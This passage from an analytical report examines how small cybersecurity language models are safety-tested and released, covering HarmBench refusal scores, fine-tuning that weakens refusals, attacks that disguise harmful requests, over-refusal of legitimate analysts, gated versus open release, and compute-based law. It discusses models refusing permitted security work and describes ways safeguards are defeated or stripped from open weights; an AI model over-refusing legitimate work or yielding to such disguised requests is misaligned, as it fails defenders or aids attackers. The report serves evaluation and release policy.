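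Cisco has published two scores for its Instruct model: 92 percent in 2025 (Weerawardhena and colleagues) and 95 percent in January 2026 (Yang and colleagues). Neither report explains the change. A difference of 3 points on 400 requests could be chance, but Llama's score fell by almost 10 points, from 72.43 percent on the earlier model page, Foundation AI's *Foundation-Sec-8B-Instruct*, to 62.75 percent in the later report. Cisco's lead over Llama thus grew from about 20 points to 32 without any announced change to either model.

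The earlier percentages correspond to whole numbers of requests out of 399, not 400, so one request may have dropped out. One missing request is far too few to explain Llama's fall, but the length limit on answers or the method of judging them could. Mazeika, Phan and colleagues (2024) found in *HarmBench* that the length of the answers alone could change measured attack success by up to 30 percent under older marking methods. Their own automatic judge agreed with people 93 percent of the time, and the others they tried agreed 64 to 88 percent of the time. Cisco doesn't say in its reports which judge it used. A buyer should compare refusal scores only if they come from the same test run.

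### How little of HarmBench concerns cyber misuse

Only 67 of the 400 requests (about 17 percent) concern cybercrime, according to a breakdown in *A Virtuous AI is an Existential Risk* (2026). Some of those involve getting past CAPTCHAs, the puzzles websites use to block automated visitors. The other 333 cover misinformation, chemical and biological weapons, drugs, harassment, other crimes and copyright. A model that helped with every cybercrime request and refused everything else would still score 83 percent.

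Copyright requests make up a quarter of the test. Under the original marking method, a model fails one only if it reproduces the protected book or song lyrics. Mazeika and colleagues suspect that smaller models often can't do this. If Cisco marked answers the same way, a small model could pass many of these requests without refusing.

The overall score can also improve while the cybercrime score hardly changes. *A Virtuous AI is an Existential Risk* tested Mistral-Large in three set-ups on the 300 requests that don't concern copyright. Between two of these set-ups, the share of requests the model helped with fell from 35 to 21 percent overall, but only from 43 to 36 percent for cybercrime, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

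Cisco's system prompt may have had a similarly uneven effect. It has one instruction to refuse requests for malware and other harmful help, and another to refuse anything not directly about cybersecurity. Five out of six HarmBench requests are about other subjects, so the model could pass on those by refusing them as off-topic. The prompt raised the number of passes by 155. Only 67 requests are about cybercrime, so at least 88 of the additional passes came from other subjects. Cisco could show how much the safety instruction contributes by publishing the cybercrime results separately and repeating the test without the off-topic rule.

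HarmBench also leaves out the requests that are hardest for a security assistant to judge. Mazeika and colleagues removed or changed requests that people might plausibly make for good reasons. They give the example of writing encryption functions, which both security software and ransomware need. Excluding such requests makes sense for a general test, because developers wouldn't want a model to refuse them. But security analysts routinely make requests like these, and a high HarmBench score doesn't show how a model handles them.

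HarmBench measures willingness more than ability, since a model that tries to write malicious code fails even if the code doesn't work. The test takes some account of what people can already find. One of the researchers spent ten minutes searching the web for help with each of 20 requests that come with specific background material, and found no help for any of them. The same search succeeded for about half the requests in two older collections. But HarmBench doesn't test whether the model's answer would have helped anyone, so a developer can't use the pass rate to measure uplift.

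AIMS's *HarmBench*, a page from a Stanford group that collects results on many tests, lists the benchmark as saturated, meaning it no longer separates the best models well. The page's results come from sending each request directly. The original HarmBench study also disguised requests with a range of attack methods, and every model it tested resisted at least one of them poorly. Weerawardhena and colleagues describe their own check as testing for "simple toxicity". A score of 95 percent is therefore weak evidence of how a model responds when users rephrase a request after the first refusal.

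### Does security training weaken refusals?

Results for CyberLLMInstruct, a collection of security examples from ElZemity and colleagues, point in the opposite direction from Cisco's. Models fine-tuned on it became easier to deceive with injected text, and their other safety scores fell too. The test used 275 hostile prompts, made by applying 11 attack methods to each of 25 weaknesses. GPT-3.5 Turbo generated the attacks, and GPT-4o scored the results from 0 (completely vulnerable) to 1 (fully secure).

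The part of the test closest to HarmBench covers illegal activity, toxic language, bias, graphic content and personal safety. On that part, Llama 3.1 8B's score fell from 0.93 to 0.20 and Phi 3 Mini's from 0.85 to 0.40. ElZemity and colleagues report lower scores for every model in every category. But Llama's score on CyberMetric's 2,000 security questions rose from 73 to 91 percent, so a buyer who looked only at knowledge tests would have seen an improvement.

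Cisco's tuned Instruct model, on the other hand, refused far more HarmBench requests than Llama did. Several differences could explain this:

- **The training examples.** ElZemity and colleagues deliberately included phishing, malware and exploits, with malware alone making up 35 percent of the examples. A model that practises answering such requests may learn to answer more of them. Cisco included some safety examples in training its Reasoning model and used people's preferences between answers in training its Instruct model.
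- **The system prompt.** Cisco tested the Instruct model with its default prompt. Yang and colleagues mention no such prompt for Llama.
- **The starting point.** Cisco trained its models from the raw version of Llama, which had no refusals to lose. Six of the seven model pages that ElZemity and colleagues cite are also for raw versions, but such high safety scores before tuning would be surprising in raw models. It is therefore unclear what training the models had already had.
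- **The test.** Cisco used HarmBench's own requests, while ElZemity and colleagues used prompts designed to defeat a model's safeguards. A model can refuse a plain request and comply with a disguised one.

The system prompt probably explains much of Cisco's result. Without it, the Reasoning model scored 8.5 points lower than Llama. If the two models had answered separate sets of 400 requests, the margin of error on that difference would be 6.8 points, so the gap is unlikely to be due to chance. Both models come from the same raw version, so Cisco's training seems to have produced weaker refusals than Meta's, and the prompt more than made up for this on HarmBench. Cisco hasn't published a score for the Instruct model without its prompt, so we can't attribute that model's lead over Llama to training alone.

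Even harmless training examples can affect refusals. *Picky LLMs and Unreliable RMs* (2025) studied safety-trained models that were then trained on an ordinary specialised task. This sometimes made them less safe, and changing only the format of the example answers could improve or worsen safety. Examples that reinforced the identity the model had learned in its safety training helped, while examples that gave it a different role could undo that training. So removing malicious examples from the data may not be enough, and a developer has to test the finished model.

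A fairly small experiment could separate these explanations. A developer would train the same chat model twice on equal amounts of security material, once with malicious requests and compliant answers and once without. The developer would then run the same test on both versions and the original, with and without the same system prompt. Testing a third version, trained on an unrelated subject such as cooking, would show how much of any loss comes from fine-tuning in general.

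Developers can also strengthen refusal training. Mazeika and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model against attacks that a program kept updating as the model learned. The strongest of these attacks then succeeded 5.9 percent of the time, compared with 31.8 percent against the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model. The training took 16 hours on eight data-centre graphics cards. It helped less against attacks unlike those used in training, and the model scored somewhat lower on a test of conversation than a comparable chat model. Mazeika and colleagues also found no link between size and resistance within a family of models, so a small model is not necessarily less reliable at refusing than a large one.

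### Refusing legitimate defenders

A model that refused every request would score 100 percent on HarmBench. Cisco doesn't report how often its models refuse legitimate work, although Weerawardhena and colleagues complain that the strict safeguards on commercial models limit their use in security. The instruction to stay on the subject of cybersecurity could cause such refusals, for example when an analyst asks for help with a spreadsheet formula or a difficult email to a supplier.

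Some of the intended uses listed by Cisco's Foundation AI are hard to tell apart in practice from the uses it excludes. The intended uses include attack plans for red teams, who test an organisation's defences by imitating attackers, but exclude attack plans against specific organisations. A real red team always targets a specific organisation, its client, which has agreed to the test. Foundation AI also rules out phishing content, although many companies send harmless phishing emails to train their staff. The model can't check who the user is or whether the client has agreed.

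A tester therefore needs two error rates:

harmful compliance = harmful requests the model helps with / all harmful requests

false refusal = legitimate requests the model refuses / all legitimate requests

Matched pairs of requests are the best way to measure refusals because they show whether the model responds to a request's purpose or just to alarming words.

| Legitimate request | Harmful counterpart |
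|---|---|
| Explain what this script from an infected laptop does | Write a script that steals passwords |
| Write a rule that detects ransomware on our file server | Write ransomware |
| Draft a phishing email for an approved staff exercise | Draft an email that tricks a bank's customers |
| Find the vulnerable file in our code and suggest a repair | Break into a company through the same flaw |

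The legitimate requests should come from the analysts' own work, with confidential details removed. Two security specialists should label them separately and leave out any request they can't agree on. The model can't fairly be marked wrong on disputed requests, but they are useful for writing the organisation's policy.

Reviewers should classify each response as a useful answer, a refusal, or an answer that avoids the question. If an analyst asks what a script does and receives a paragraph on safe computing, the model has in effect refused. Reviewers also need to test requests with and without their context, because a line such as "this is an approved exercise" may reduce false refusals but also gives a dishonest user an easy excuse.

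HarmBench's 67 cybercrime requests are too few to measure a model's refusal rate precisely. At a true refusal rate of 93 percent, the margin of error is about 6 points, and reducing it to 3 points takes about 280 requests. If a model complies with none of the 67 requests, its true compliance rate could still be as high as 4.5 percent.

The right balance between blocking harmful requests and answering legitimate ones depends on who uses the model. Suppose one set-up refuses 98 percent of harmful requests and 12 percent of legitimate ones, while another refuses 90 percent of harmful requests and 2 percent of legitimate ones. A SOC whose staff send 500 legitimate requests a day would lose 60 answers with the first and 10 with the second. It knows its users and can keep records of what they ask, so it would probably choose the second. A website that lets anyone use the model anonymously has more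 reason to choose the first.

Filters add their own false refusals. If the model wrongly refuses 5 percent of legitimate requests and a filter blocks 4 percent of the rest, 1 − 0.95 × 0.96 = 8.8 percent of legitimate requests fail. Adding a filter raised the Reasoning model's HarmBench score by 5.25 points, but only a test on legitimate requests can show how many of them it blocks. That test should include captured malware and phishing emails, because analysts paste these in as evidence and the filter checks them too.

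### Choosing how to release a model

Anyone who has a model's open weights can remove its system prompt, filters and refusals. These safeguards still help an honest organisation prevent careless use, but a developer can't rely on them to stop a determined attacker. That leaves the developer to decide whether to publish the weights, which versions to publish and on what terms.

| Model | What outsiders can get | Conditions | What the developer can do later |
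|---|---|---|---|
| Antares-350M and Antares-1B | Weights | Defensive use only | Pursue known violators and change the terms for new versions |
| Antares-3B | Nothing | Cisco's internal use | Decide again at any time |
| Foundation-Sec-8B-Instruct and -Reasoning | Weights | A licence notice and lists of intended and unintended uses | Stop offering the files, but not recall copies |
| CyberPal 2.0 | Weights | IBM promises responsible-use terms and filters | Depends on the final terms |
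| Claude Fable 5.2 | A hosted service | Generally available, with cyber safeguards | Monitor use, change safeguards and close accounts |
| Claude Mythos 5.2 | A hosted service | By application | The same, with more knowledge of each user |

The terms that Vijay and colleagues describe for the two smaller Antares models, which search code for vulnerabilities, allow defensive research, assessment and repair. They prohibit offensive operations, malware development, stealing credentials, and finding or exploiting vulnerabilities without authorisation. Researchers often look for flaws in public code without asking its maintainers and then report what they find. Cisco could clarify whether this counts as authorised.

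Withholding Antares-3B keeps less capability from the public than its size suggests, because the published Antares-1B scored nearly as high on Cisco's test. The larger model was more precise, so it would save an attacker some checking. Vijay and colleagues call it their most competitive variant but don't say why they withheld it. They may have been concerned about misuse or wanted to keep a commercial advantage. If they were concerned about misuse, they should also explain why they published a model with nearly the same score.

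Foundation-Sec has spread too widely for Cisco to take it back. Its download pages showed 11,134 downloads of the Instruct model and 8,197 of the Reasoning model in a single month. Many of these may be repeat or automated downloads, but some copies are certainly outside Cisco's control. Offering the model for download poses a modest risk because its main advantage is classifying vulnerabilities. It would be harder to defend releasing a model this way if it could carry out most of an attack.

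Like Cisco's filters, the ones IBM has promised for CyberPal work only where someone runs them. Criminals will ignore IBM's terms, but the terms could still help a company's lawyers determine what its staff may do, and give a site that hosts modified copies a reason to remove those that break the rules. To make the promise meaningful, IBM would need to publish the exact wording of the terms, the filter it recommends, and that filter's error rates on security requests.

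Anthropic offers its newest frontier model in two versions, Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2. Anyone can use Fable, which has strong cyber safeguards, while organisations doing cybersecurity or biomedical research can apply for Mythos. OpenAI also restricts access to its cyber models. Both companies can therefore answer the same question differently depending on who asks, which addresses the problem that red teams and criminals use the same words.

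Gated access excludes some defenders along with the attackers. A small hospital may not have the staff to complete an application, and an organisation with a closed network can't use a hosted model. Small open models are most useful to these defenders. Gating also requires the provider to distinguish a real security firm from a fake one, and an approved user's account can be stolen.

A developer has options between publishing everything and publishing nothing. It can give the weights to known organisations under contract, which allows use on a closed network but risks a leak. It can publish a model that reads and explains but provide only hosted access to one that takes actions. It can also give a model that finds flaws to maintainers of widely used software several months before releasing it to everyone. This early access helps only if the maintainers use it to repair the flaws, so the developer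 should ask for evidence of repairs before the general release.

### What the law requires

The newest AI laws mostly set their limits by training compute or revenue, and small specialised models fall well below the compute limits for the strictest duties. A common estimate of training compute is

compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Meta trained Llama 3.1 on about 15 trillion tokens. Training the 8-billion-parameter version therefore took about 6 × (8 × 10⁹) × (15 × 10¹²) = 7.2 × 10²³ operations.

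The European Union's AI Act has applied its rules for general-purpose models to new models since August 2025. Under the European Commission's guidelines, a model that can generate text normally counts as general-purpose if its training took more than 10²³ operations. Llama 3.1-8B exceeds that threshold. Above 10²⁵ operations, the Act presumes that a model poses a systemic risk, which brings stricter duties such as testing for serious dangers. Llama 3.1-8B took about one-fourteenth of that amount, although the Commission can also designate a model as a systemic risk for other reasons. A model the size of Antares-350M would need about 48 trillion training tokens to reach even the 10²³ threshold.

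A company that modifies someone else's general-purpose model normally becomes the provider of a new one only if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. For Llama 3.1-8B, a third is 2.4 × 10²³ operations. Cisco's continued pretraining on 5.1 billion tokens took about 6 × (8 × 10⁹) × (5.1 × 10⁹) = 2.4 × 10²⁰ operations, a thousandth of that limit. Even with the higher figure of 8 billion tokens, or several further rounds of tuning, Cisco would be far below the limit. Tuning a model for one SOC takes much less compute than Cisco's pretraining.

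| Rule | Limit | Foundation-Sec-8B |
|---|---|---|
| EU: general-purpose model | 10²³ operations | The original Llama model is above it |
| EU: modifier becomes a provider | A third of the original compute | About a thousand times below |
| EU: presumed systemic risk | 10²⁵ operations | About 14 times below |
| California: frontier model | 10²⁶ operations | About 140 times below |

California's SB 53 has been in force since January 2026. Its main duties, such as publishing a safety framework, fall on developers that have trained a frontier model and have more than $500 million in annual revenue. Cisco and IBM exceed that revenue, but training an 8-billion-parameter model takes far less compute than the law's threshold for a frontier model. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and also applies to frontier developers with revenue above $500 million. A similar Illinois law takes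 effect at the same time and also requires yearly independent audits from 2028.

These laws leave most decisions about releasing a small security model to its developer. Other laws still apply, including those on contracts, privacy and breaking into computers. Compute is a poor guide to the risk from a specialised model. Antares-3B came close to GPT-5.5 at finding vulnerable files, and no compute limit would have singled it out. A developer can meet every legal requirement and still not know whether the model helps attackers.

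### A release checklist

The first four steps produce the measurements, and the others turn them into a decision.

1. **Choose the comparison.** Find the strongest model, general or specialised, that anyone can already download and run at a similar cost.
2. **Test complete tasks with the safeguards off.** A refusal hides what the model can do. For open weights, the decision should rest on what the model can do without its prompt, filters or refusals.
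3. **Test every version separately.** A smaller version may be nearly as capable as the one the developer intends to keep back. The tests should also include the search tools and command-line programs that will come with the model.
4. **Measure both refusal errors.** Use the exact prompt and filter that ordinary users will get, and publish the results for cyber requests separately from the rest.
5. **Set the limit before seeing the results.** Someone outside the team that built the model should agree to it.
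6. **Use the upper end of the margin of error.** Suppose two models each attempt a separate set of 500 tasks and succeed about 30 percent of the time. The margin on the difference is about 5.7 points. If the measured uplift is 2 points, the true figure could be nearly 8, which would exceed a limit of 5.
7. **Write terms that a security team can apply.** They should say whether paid penetration tests, staff phishing exercises and unrequested searches of public code are allowed.
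8. **Name someone to receive reports of misuse,** and decide in advance what evidence would stop the release of the next version.

The table shows one way the measured uplift could determine the form of release. The developer and outside reviewers should set the limits.

| Result compared with the best open alternative | Release | Condition |
|---|---|---|
| Upper end of the uplift estimate is below the limit | Open weights with terms of use | Repeat the comparison for each new version |
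| Clear uplift in finding flaws, with similar gains for maintainers | Early access for maintainers, then a new decision | Maintainers have repaired most of the serious flaws found |
| Clear uplift in carrying out attacks | Hosted access for vetted users | The provider can detect misuse and close accounts |
| Uplift too uncertain to judge | Limited trial with known organisations | Enough further tests to narrow the margin |

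A developer who starts with restricted access can publish the weights later if the uplift turns out to be small or other open models catch up. Published weights can't be recalled, so an unclear result is a reason to wait.
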